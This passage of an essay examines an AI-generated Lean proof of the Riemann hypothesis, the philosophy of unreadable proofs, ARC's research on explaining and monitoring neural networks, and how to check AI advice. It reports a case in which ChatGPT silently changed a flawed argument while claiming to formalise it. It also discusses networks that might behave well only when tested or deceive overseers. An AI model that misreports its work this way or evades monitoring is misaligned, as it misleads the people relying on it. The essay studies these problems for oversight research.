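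A written version did exist, but Alpöge decided it was not fit to post. He said its first theorem began by pointing out that a number other than ½ must be either more or less than ½. He gave the document's length as more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

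Not every AI proof is like this. On 6 October OpenAI had announced 377 results, including a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". This weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis says that the error in estimating the number of primes up to x is at most roughly x raised to some fixed power below 1, which need not be 1/2. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts unpacked the proof within two weeks and found no new concepts in it, only unexpected connections between old ones. Two of the number theorists who worked on it, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had pioneered some of the techniques it uses.

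Much therefore depends on who is available to read a proof. The people who received the quasi-Riemann proof already knew its ingredients. Torres reports a remark by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that the full Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, and few people know all of that.

By contrast, specialists knew why Fermat's Last Theorem was true before a computer had checked the proof. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, which took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how, thirty years later, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. It came to 13 million lines of Lean, not far from the length of the Riemann proof. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard, who holds a grant to do the same formalisation by hand, said that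 Claude's proof tells us nothing about mathematics. The code only made specialists more certain that the theorem was true.

### Making the proof shorter and clearer

After the Riemann proof passed its checks, people began to rework it. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a new Lean proof of the same theorems in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein reports that the compact edition passed all its checks the next day, including runs through six kernels. It is more than 200 times shorter than the original, so most of the original was unnecessary. But shorter proofs aren't always clearer, and the edition meant for readers is about four times as long as the compact one.

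Rubinstein also wrote a working guide with the help of three AI systems. The second version, which is 265 pages long, came out two days after Alpöge's release. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a certain sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that it proves from the published literature. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, which it states in classical terms but does not prove. A reader of the guide can see how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the main inequality, but still has to trust the Lean code for a proof of that inequality.

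McBurnett lists several other efforts. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had Claude draft a 73-page account that identifies exactly which steps it accepts without proof. Within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom had extended the method to similar hypotheses about whole families of number systems, although its results still depend on three published theorems. Applying a result to new cases is one of the usual signs of understanding, but AI did much of the work in this case, so it is hard to tell how much of the understanding belonged to people.

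On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), although by then nobody needed a lecture to find out whether the theorem was true.

Formal code can itself help with this kind of work. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant, the mathematician Peter Scholze had small lingering doubts about a difficult proof of his own. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean with only minor corrections, and also simplified it, all without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". Someone who removes a step or weakens an assumption finds out at once whether the rest still works, which makes it safer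 to experiment with a proof that no one person has in their head.

### When the prose does not match the proof

Another problem is that Lean has checked the code of the Riemann proof but not the guides to it. The same gap exists whenever an AI produces both a readable paper and a Lean proof. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a Computational Complexity blog post from the following day, notes that OpenAI had formulated its results fully in Lean.

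Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that people tend to confuse. The first is to produce a Lean proof that compiles, given a written proof and a theorem already stated in Lean. The second is to translate the written text faithfully, so that every definition and argument in the code means the same as its counterpart in the text. An AI can succeed at the first task by ignoring the written proof and finding its own.

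In one example, ChatGPT was given a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. Asked to write "this argument" in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that the code compiled would conclude that the original argument was sound.

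In a second example, the written proof was correct, and the chatbot returned a correct proof that used a different argument. Both examples are small and came from chats with a general-purpose model, so they show that this can happen, but not how often it does.

The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code sometimes prove similar results differently. For an estimate in one lemma, the paper requires a function to be smooth enough to control four more derivatives than the estimate involves, and the closest theorem in the code requires five more. The two proofs use different infinite series, whose terms shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency in the paper and the inverse fourth power in the code. The paper and the code also give different bounds for a quantity involving pressure, and prove them with substantially different arguments.

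The Lean code doesn't support the lemma as printed, though Bastounis and colleagues are careful not to say that the written proof is wrong. In the first case the written proof seems fine, since in two dimensions a series whose terms shrink like the cube of the frequency converges. The mismatch doesn't threaten the theorem either, because the Lean proof reaches the theorem's conclusion with the weaker estimate. But another mathematician who used the paper's lemma elsewhere, trusting the words "verified in Lean", would be relying on a claim that no computer had checked.

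They also prove that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. In a precise sense, the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no computer can do in general. But this result is about all possible texts, and it is still possible to compare one lemma with its translation. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to look for mistranslations in the first lemma, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes.

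As Torres points out, Alpöge's original release avoided the problem because it had no written proof that could differ from the code. The explanations people have written since can differ from it. Rubinstein and Adriazola handle this most usefully, by marking where their own arguments stop and the reader has to rely on the code.

### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers had a version of this argument fifty years ago. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of nearly two thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, a computer verified that the smallest such map could not contain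 it. The checking took over a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could go through it by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-colour argument as a proof changes what the word "proof" means. Proofs are normally convincing, logicians can formalize them, and a competent person can check them from beginning to end. The four-colour proof lacks this last property, which Tymoczko called surveyability. Mathematicians accept a key part of the argument because a machine ran it, and people learn from experience how reliable a machine is. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians' knowledge of the theorem therefore rests partly on something like an experiment.

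Tymoczko made the point with a story about a Martian genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems, and at first his colleagues can follow the proofs. Then the proofs become too long for them, and he just tells them he has checked the result. Since Simon has always been right, "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in Martian proofs. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, even if we have better grounds for trusting computers.

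Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people recognise one. On Teller's view, a valid argument is already a proof before anyone checks it, and people can find out that it is valid by surveying it themselves or by using a computer. Checking a long proof by machine extends people's abilities, much as pencil and paper do, without changing what "proof" means.

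The Riemann case improves on Simon in that nobody had to take Claude's word for the result. Dozens of people reran the checks, using programs written by people with no stake in it. The case is worse in that people at first lacked the argument itself. Readers of Appel and Haken knew the strategy and could see why success on every item of the list would prove the four-colour theorem, so the machine was checking many similar cases within an argument they understood. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal verification of the theorem, which removed most of the remaining doubt about the computer's part in the proof but did not give anyone a shorter reason why four colours are enough.

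### Does an unreadable proof count?

For some uses of a theorem, it is enough to know that the theorem is true. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these now hold without the "if". One of them, which follows from work by Gary Miller in the 1970s that Eric Bach later sharpened, is that an odd number n is certainly prime if it passes a quick test for every base up to 2(ln n)². For a number of a hundred digits, that is about 106,000 quick tests. The guarantee depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved until November. A programmer can now rely on the method without knowing anything about theta lifts, and a correct proof of any length is enough for that.

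De Toffoli and Duede take nearly the opposite view in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable, and must be both to justify mathematical beliefs. On their account, a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe that does not depend on anyone's word, since a reader can in principle check it alone. They would say that someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because a computer accepted 17 million lines has no such reason and is only trusting a computer instead of a person.

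This describes something most mathematicians feel, but it is too demanding as an account of justification. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians routinely trust one another about work outside their own field, and that published proofs have gaps and small errors. Nearly everyone who believes Fermat's Last Theorem does so on the word of specialists, without having gone through Wiles's 129 pages. Anyone who compiles Alpöge's code has better evidence than that.

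Writing a proof for human readers doesn't guarantee that it is correct either. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then put the proof into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

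In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao takes a position between these two. Writing in August, three months before the Riemann proof, he warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human could explain. Tao divides problem-solving into five stages. Someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, and someone explains it clearly in writing. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it, and finally the field absorbs it into its definitive theory and textbooks, where the result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao thinks this last stage is the slowest and the most valuable. Many applications become possible only after it, and AI systems learned from the textbooks it produced.

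Tao expects AI to speed up the first two stages much more than the others, so that verified proofs accumulate faster than people can absorb them. On 20 November he had three new examples, which he ranked in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by how well digested they were. The best digested was a readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down. The second was a new Navier–Stokes proof whose strategy was clear but whose paper needed more work. The Riemann proof was the least digested.

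Better writing by AI may not solve the problem. Tao observes that AI-written proofs tend to dwell on trivialities and rush the interesting parts. The opening of Claude's written version, with its remark about numbers that are not ½, is a good example of dwelling on trivialities. But Tao also worries about proofs that read too smoothly. People writing up a proof usually leave traces of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. If an AI removes the traces, the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, and readers may think they have followed more than they have.

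Tao therefore proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that people should regard a proof nobody can explain as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified. This is a sensible rule for journals, but it should not apply to every release of a result. Alpöge could not have given such a talk on 20 November, so the rule would have stopped him from releasing his code. Because he released it, other people had a much shorter proof and the beginnings of an explanation within a week.

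### Is it justification that is missing?

Tao takes his standard from the geometer William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians should measure their success by whether they help people understand and think more clearly about mathematics. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes Thurston's blunter statement that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves.

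In the same 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, Thurston thought the dispute about the four-colour theorem arose mainly because people wanted to understand the proof, in addition to knowing that the theorem is true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the correctness of the proof. If he was right, Tymoczko and Teller's debate about justification did not address the actual complaint.

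The response to the Riemann proof supports Thurston's view. Checking the proof with extra kernels made people more certain that the theorem is true, but nobody proposed running another twenty to learn why. The thirteen unproved hypotheses in Rubinstein's guide would have made it worthless as a proof, but the guide was still useful because he wrote it for a different purpose.

Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the field. He came to think that they had wanted the way of thinking behind his theorems, which his papers did not convey. This is only his recollection, and fashion may have played a part, but it suggests that producing many correct results quickly can leave a subject with fewer people able to take it further.

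*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes the same loss in terms of incentives. Finding a proof used to be a good sign that somebody had understood something, so universities could encourage understanding by rewarding proofs. Now that machines produce proofs separately from understanding, Sanderson suggests also giving academic credit for what he calls "motivated explanations". Philosophers still disagree about what makes a proof explanatory, so it may not be easy to decide who deserves the credit.

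The evidence for the Riemann hypothesis itself is about as good as evidence gets. But in November, people could not say which parts of the argument matter, where else those parts would work, or what would make them fail.

Knowing why a result holds can also reveal that the formal statement was not the intended one. This might be the only warning anyone gets when the statement is long or unfamiliar, though it hardly matters for one as short and well studied as the Riemann hypothesis. For example, a person who sees that Lean has proved n − (n + 1) = 0 for natural numbers, and asks why, will soon find out that Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 when the usual answer would be negative.

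## Can the amount of explanation in an argument be measured?

Most people would say the proof about evenly spaced digits explains more than sixteen separate divisions by 37 do, but it is hard to say how much more. Length alone is a poor measure, as the compact Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have a practical reason to want a better measure of explanation. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs that multiply and add huge quantities of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and the resulting network can work very well without anyone knowing why. For example, Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he can test how often the AI model GPT-5.6 solves random maths problems, but cannot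 predict that rate by analysing how the model works. Two research programmes have tried to measure how much of a network's behaviour an argument explains.

### Proving that a network works

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small networks, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were transformers, the type behind today's chatbots, but with only one layer. On average, they were right for 99.92% of all possible lists of four numbers.

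The researchers then looked for proofs that a network is right at least a certain percentage of the time. The obvious method is to run the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists. Like the sixteen divisions, this brute-force proof gives an exact answer and doesn't require understanding how the network works. But it takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the list would multiply that number by more than 64.

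To shorten the proof, the researchers had to use facts about the network. One part of the network determines how much attention each number in the list gets, and another copies the numbers that get attention into the output. Attention rises steeply with size, so 41 gets about 3.4 times as much as 40. The largest number therefore dominates the output. A third part, which connects the last number in the list directly to the output, has little effect.

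Knowing that the network consists of these three parts is enough for a much shorter proof. The researchers can then show that a network must be right about many cases if it is right about certain simpler ones. To prove it right about the list 3, 17, 50, 8, for example, they only need to check lists made up of the largest number, 50, the last number, 8, and at most one of the other two. The number of cases to check grows with the cube of the range of numbers, so they call this the cubic proof. Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention rises with a number's size to deal with many small numbers at once.

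| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Best sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2.1 million | 8,000 |

The last column is the researchers' measure of what a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the quantities someone would still have to find by observation even if all the proof's assumptions about the network's structure are right. Across the 102 kinds of proof they tried, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer such quantities.

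Length has to be weighed against the strength of the guarantee, because the shortest proof proves only that the network is right at least 0% of the time. The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Kitcher's account of explanation involves a similar trade-off, but here both length and strength are measured.

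The strength of the guarantee is also evidence of whether the explanation is faithful. Some of the sub-cubic proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number, which is nearly true. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for the networks where this assumption was closer to true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations that researchers found by other methods, and cites two more papers that develop the approach.

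In the original study, the proofs were used only to grade explanations. Gross and colleagues worked out how the network operates before they wrote the proofs, and they report that the proofs gave them no substantially new insights. Although they chose a very simple task, they could not find a way to prove with little computation that the copying part of the network works.

The worst problem was small errors that follow no pattern, because a proof has to allow for the most harmful way they could combine. If a carpenter stacks a hundred boards, each up to a millimetre too thick or too thin, he can guarantee only that the stack is within ten centimetres of the intended height, although it will usually be within one centimetre if the errors are independent. In the network, allowing for a similar worst case made the guaranteed limit on one error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error,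 so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

### Explanations that can be revised

ARC supported this project but concluded from it that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, released alongside the paper, argues that it is too hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, about a tenth of the known digits of pi are 0, and mathematicians expect this to continue forever, but nobody at the time had a proof.

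They expect it because they know of nothing about pi that would favour one digit over another. ARC calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. It gives a best guess by assuming that things are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For the share of zeros among pi's digits, the best guess is 1/10. If someone found a pattern in the digits, the guess would have to change, even though the original reasoning contained no mistake. A valid proof never needs this kind of revision. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, proposed writing such arguments in a formal language so that a computer could use them to analyse neural networks.

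A heuristic explanation can give the reason for a result before anyone has a proof. Of the odd primes below 100, thirteen leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and eleven leave a remainder of 1. In a certain sense this imbalance continues, and mathematicians have a good heuristic account of why, but when ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* discussed it in February 2025, the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis itself was the reverse case, a result with a proof but no good account of why it holds.

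ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the small errors instead of assuming the worst about them. The estimates came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did, although they could be wrong.

### Counting surprise

A heuristic explanation doesn't prove anything, so we need another way to tell good ones from bad ones. ARC proposes a method called surprise accounting, which adds how surprising the result still is once someone has the explanation to how surprising the explanation itself is. Surprise is measured in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling one toss of a fair coin, so ten correct calls in a row are worth ten bits.

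The circuit below is a small example of the kind ARC uses. It has six inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. AND gives TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, OR gives TRUE if at least one is, and NOT swaps TRUE and FALSE.

```
top:     ((a AND b) OR (c AND NOT d)) AND (e OR f)
bottom:  ((NOT a OR NOT b) AND (NOT c OR d)) OR (NOT e AND NOT f)
output:  top OR bottom
```

The output is TRUE for all 64 possible settings of the inputs. If each output were decided by a coin toss, that would be 64 bits of surprise.

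Part of the reason is that the circuit ends with an OR. If the top and bottom halves behaved like independent coin tosses, the OR would give TRUE three times out of four. Each TRUE then carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, of information, and 64 of them carry 26.6 bits. The explanation takes one bit to state, because the last gate could just as well have been an AND.

The full reason is that the bottom half is the opposite of the top half. Wherever the top has an AND, the bottom has an OR, and vice versa. Every input that appears plain in one half appears with a NOT in the other. By De Morgan's laws of logic, these changes turn any such expression into its opposite, so one of the two halves must be TRUE whatever the inputs are.

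This explanation leaves no surprise in the output, but it relies on many details matching. Each half has five gates, and all five pairs match as required, which adds five bits. A NOT could also have appeared on any of the six inputs or the five later connections. The bottom half has or lacks a NOT in each of these eleven places exactly as the pattern requires, which adds another eleven bits. The final OR adds one more, for a total of 17.

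| Explanation | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise left in the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 26.6 | 27.6 |
| The halves are opposites | 17 | 0 | 17 |

The advantage grows quickly with the size of the circuit. A circuit of this kind with n inputs has 2ⁿ rows to explain, and the full reason takes 3n − 1 bits. With twenty inputs, that is 59 bits instead of more than a million.

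An observation can also be true but nearly useless on its own. In ARC's example, which has eight inputs, noticing the final OR reduces the total from 256 bits to 107.25. Noticing the pattern of NOTs then reduces it only to 107.17, because this adds almost as many bits as it removes. Also noticing the pattern of ANDs and ORs brings the total down to 23.

The same reasoning helps with explanations in ordinary language, even though nobody can calculate their totals in bits. Suppose a consultant explains why ten shops all had a good year by naming a different lucky circumstance for each one. Every circumstance may be real, but the explanation relies on about ten coincidences. A single cause that accounts for all ten good years would have a much lower total.

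The numbers depend on what someone counts as a coincidence. The final OR counts as one bit only if an AND was equally likely, and an engineer who knew that circuits of this type usually end in an OR would count it as less. The right number of bits is clear for a circuit whose makers chose its gates at random, but far less clear for a network whose weights result from months of training.

### Is there always a reason?

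Surprise accounting is most useful if surprising facts generally have explanations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed the no-coincidence principle, which is that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 3 made up 11% of the digits of pi instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. The calculator numbers also fit the principle. If each of the sixteen had an independent one-in-37 chance of being divisible by 37, the chance that all of them would be is about one in 10²⁵. All sixteen are divisible by 37, and there turned out to be a reason.

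Under the principle, only coincidences well beyond what luck would produce need explaining. Jacob Hilton of ARC points out that if someone can describe about a thousand possibilities, each with a 1% chance of happening, about ten of them should happen by luck.

ARC has tried to turn the principle into a precise conjecture about circuits whose inputs and outputs are strings of 3n bits, with no two inputs giving the same output. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10 and outputs are matched one-to-one with inputs at random, about a thousand inputs should end in ten zeros and give outputs that do too, and the chance that none does is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns final zeros into ones.

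The conjecture says that some fast program can check short explanations of this property. The program must accept at least one explanation for every circuit that has the property, and none for 99% of random circuits. Unlike a proof checker, it may sometimes accept an explanation for a circuit that lacks the property. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim in computer science that most experts think is false. ARC says that a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction.

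### Good behaviour for an unusual reason

A trained network's good performance is a coincidence of this kind, since random weights would almost never perform so well. ARC hopes to find the reason for this performance and use it to notice when a network produces a good result for a different reason than usual. It calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, describes the aim as detecting bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it would look like.

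ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of an AI that predicts what security cameras will show over the next hour in a vault containing a diamond. Usually it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it would predict the same picture if it expected a thief to tamper with the cameras. The predictions alone don't distinguish these cases, but someone who knows why the AI usually predicts the picture might notice that the usual reason is missing this time. Mechanistic anomaly detection would look for the reason in the network's workings, so it would not depend on the AI giving honest answers about its reasons.

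ARC wants a program, not a person, to use these explanations, which it expects to be as large as the network and perhaps just as incomprehensible. Such a program could apply an explanation to new cases and detect when it fails, which are two of the usual signs of understanding, but no person would understand the network any better. That might be enough for a burglar alarm, but it would not satisfy the mathematicians who went to hear Jack Thorne.

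### Objections and progress

The most basic objection is that nobody has fully defined what these explanations are. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, wrote in his 2025 post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that it is "always a little fuzzy" what it means to have explained a model's behaviour well enough. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes difficulties with ARC's earlier attempts to set formal requirements, and suggests building statistical models of a network's internal activity as another approach.

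ARC has responded by setting itself a test that it can clearly pass or fail. The standard way to estimate a network's average output is to run the network on a random sample of inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of doing at least as well by reasoning from the network's structure, which ARC calls "mechanistic" reasoning. According to ARC, sampling shows only that there is some reason for a result, while a mechanistic method finds the reason. This is very nearly Aristotle's distinction between the fact and the reasoned fact.

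The rule against relying on samples is strict. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs someone tries, out of about a million. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic method without an explanation for those outputs would put it at 0.0001, because the hundred results don't change its estimate for the inputs nobody has tried. The rule is there because sampling would be misleading if a network behaved well only when people were testing it. If the output really is always 1, ARC thinks there must be a short explanation of why, and the method should change its estimate for the untried inputs only when it has one.

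Even so, Michael Winer of ARC wrote in 2026 that the organisation still had no clear definition of "mechanistic". He also said that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on the topic had mostly been set aside.

A second doubt is whether any of this can work for large networks. The best result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studied simple networks with random weights. The method starts with a statistical description of the inputs, including their averages and how they vary together, and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes that description. For networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation.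 With four hidden layers, it was ten to a hundred times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

The method was especially good at estimating the chance of rare events. Using only the computation needed to draw about 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%. That many samples would probably not have included even one such event. This matters for safety because the worst things an AI might do may also be too rare to show up in tests.

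However, these networks have random weights, so they contain no learned structure for an explanation to point out. The result supports ARC's default assumption that things are unrelated, but it doesn't show that anyone can find out why a trained network works. ARC has announced a contest to improve the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes, and admits in the announcement that even tiny trained networks are hard. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier work on small transformers, in which methods that used the network's internals did better than simple sampling but worse than some other approaches.

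There is also an argument from cryptography that some networks may be impossible to explain from their weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing more than running it. Winer answers that ARC would watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears. This makes sense, but he says that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find and use such structure.

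The third objection is that some regularities have no mechanism inside the network that could explain them. For example, a certain share of a chatbot's requests may be for help with homework, and no analysis of its weights will show why that share isn't larger, because the share is a fact about the world. But if researchers are allowed to accept some regularities without explanation, they might also accept without explanation that the chatbot behaves well whenever they test it, which is what they wanted to explain.

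Winer thinks researchers can safely sample the data but should not trust samples of the network's behaviour, because training has shaped the weights to look good to people, possibly by deceiving them. Nothing has shaped people's homework habits to deceive anyone, so those can be measured by sampling. The distinction is a good one except, as Winer acknowledges, when somebody has tampered with the data. But it may be hard to apply because a network absorbs so much of its behaviour from the data, and Winer says ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

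Christiano separates two bets that the programme depends on. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to the second bet, that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and says that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

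## What makes a justification checkable and not merely plausible?

ARC's research may one day let computers measure explanations, but people already have to decide whether to act on advice from AI. They usually have little time and are given an answer with a few paragraphs supporting it. They can at least ask whether those paragraphs are checkable.

### Four tests

A checkable justification must meet four conditions. Its claims must be separate and explicit. Testing each claim must take less work than redoing the whole analysis. Any false claim must fail when tested. The conclusion must follow from the claims, so that anyone who accepts all of them has to accept the conclusion.

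Many justifications fail because they combine several claims. Suppose an AI says that a shop is struggling because its expensive location puts customers off. This says that the shop is struggling, that the location is expensive and that customers stay away because of it. A manager who finds that the rent is normal can't tell how much of the explanation is still true. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that splits AI answers about scientific papers into separate claims and looks for evidence for each one. Each claim it extracts from a paper has to be a statement that makes a single point, makes sense on its own, matches the source and can be compared with evidence. These are good rules for business advice too.

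The effort needed to check a justification matters because people can always ignore it and do the work themselves. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compares the most useful explanations to solutions of a well-known kind of computing problem, in which finding an answer may take an enormous search but checking one is quick. For example, it can be very hard to colour a large map with only three colours so that no neighbours match, but anyone can check a finished map by looking once at each border.

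Even an easy test is useless if it would come out the same way whether or not the claim was true. If an AI says that a shop does well because its customers are loyal, the manager might confirm that most of them come back every month, but they would also come back if it were the only shop in town. The manager would learn more by seeing whether they keep coming after a rival opens nearby.

Every claim in a justification may be true and still not give the conclusion enough support. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that says which of a maze's three exits is closest and draws a path to it. Anyone can confirm that the path is open, but another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld expect the explanation to help only if it shows the shortest path to each of the three exits. Similarly, when advice says one plan is the best, a justification that discusses only that plan leaves out the comparison with the others.

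### A price rise

Suppose an AI advises a chain of shops to raise the price of a lamp from $100 to $110. Each lamp costs the chain $60, so the profit per lamp would rise from $40 to $50. Eighty lamps at a profit of $50 earn the same total profit as a hundred at $40, so the higher price increases total profit if the number sold falls by less than 20%. The AI predicts a fall of 12%. For every 1,000 lamps the chain sells now, it would sell 880, and its profit would rise from $40,000 to $44,000. The AI also predicts that competitors will not respond.

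| Claim | How to test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The rise pays if sales fall by less than 20% | Redo the arithmetic | A mistake in the sums |
| Each lamp costs $60 | Look at the supplier's invoices | A different figure |
| Sales will fall by 12% | Charge $110 in a few shops and compare them with similar shops | A much larger or smaller fall |
| Competitors will not respond | Nothing can settle this beforehand | A rival's price cut after the rise |

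The trial doesn't have to confirm the 12% figure. If sales in the trial shops fell by 16%, the prediction would be wrong but the advice would still be right, because 840 lamps at $50 bring in $42,000. The chain needs to know only that the fall is less than 20%, and a fairly rough trial may be enough for that. But some customers may buy the lamp at another of the chain's shops for $100, which would make the fall look larger than it would be. A short trial may also miss customers who drift away slowly.

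The trial can't settle the claim about competitors either, because they may ignore a higher price in six shops but react to one in every shop. The chain can look up what they did after its last few price rises, but they may behave differently this time. It can also calculate how likely a response would have to be before the price rise stopped being worthwhile. Suppose a response would make sales fall by 25%. Profit would then fall by $2,500 to $37,500, whereas it would rise by $4,000 if competitors did nothing. On these figures, the price rise increases profit on average as long as the chance of a response is below about 62%, so the manager can justify it without assuming that competitors will do nothing.

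Writing the claims out also makes it easier to notice a missing one. The calculation assumes that a lamp will still cost $60 when the chain orders fewer of them. If the supplier charges $65 for smaller orders, the chain will make $45 on each of 880 lamps, or $39,600, slightly less than it makes now. And even if all the claims hold, they show only that $110 is better than $100, and a price of $105 or $115 might be better still.

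A different justification for the same advice might read: "A measured price adjustment will bring the lamp into line with the quality that customers already associate with the brand. Today's shoppers care more about trust than about small differences in price, and a confident position will support sustainable growth." It is hard to find anything in this that could turn out to be false, though it sounds sensible. It contains no numbers, so it supports a rise to $130 just as well, and it would read the same if each lamp cost the chain $90. With a few changes it could even support a price cut, since shoppers who trust a brand might reward it for good value. The claim about shoppers would be testable if it said how many would still buy the lamp at $110, but it would then repeat the earlier prediction of 12%.

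AI advice may often be plausible but hard to check. Nias, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, had people rate 240 AI answers to practical questions, such as whether to engage or withdraw on meeting another ship. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers averaged above 3.4 for plausibility but only 2.43 for how openly they showed their sources, assumptions and reasoning. The raters often disagreed, especially about openness, so the exact figures don't mean much.

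### Who is doing the checking?

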